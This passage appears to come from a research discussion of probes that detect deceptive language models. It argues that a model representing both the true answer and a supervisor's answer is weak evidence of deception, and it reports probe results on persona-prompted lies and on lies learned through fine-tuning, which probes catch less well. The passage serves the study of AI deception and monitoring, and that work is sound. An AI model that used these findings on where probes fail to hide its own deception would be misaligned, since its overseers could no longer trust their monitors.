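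This reply is persuasive about detection, but it doesn't make representing both answers good evidence of deception. Suppose one student in 50 is deceptive, and every deceptive student represents both the truth and the supervisor's answer. If 80% of the other students do too, finding both answers in a student raises the chance that it is deceptive only from 2% to about 2.5%. If just 10% of the others do, the chance rises to 17%. The evidence is weaker the more common it is for ordinary students to represent both answers, and the original argument assumes that they do.

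The practical side of the reply has better support. A supervisor who can't check answers to hard questions can still tell a model to answer easy ones falsely, which creates examples where the model's output differs from the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues added such examples to a probe's training data. They tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, placing true and false responses after the same persona prompt. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.33 to 0.90 for earlier probes.

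However, those personas came from prompts, and lies that a model learns through fine-tuning are harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on models' activations while the models answered "did you lie?". Median accuracy, with lies and honest answers weighted equally, was 81% when prompts induced the lying and 65% when fine-tuning did. When a prompt was used to reproduce the behavior of the models that hid the user's gender, accuracy was 85%, which suggests that the fine-tuning itself had weakened the signal.
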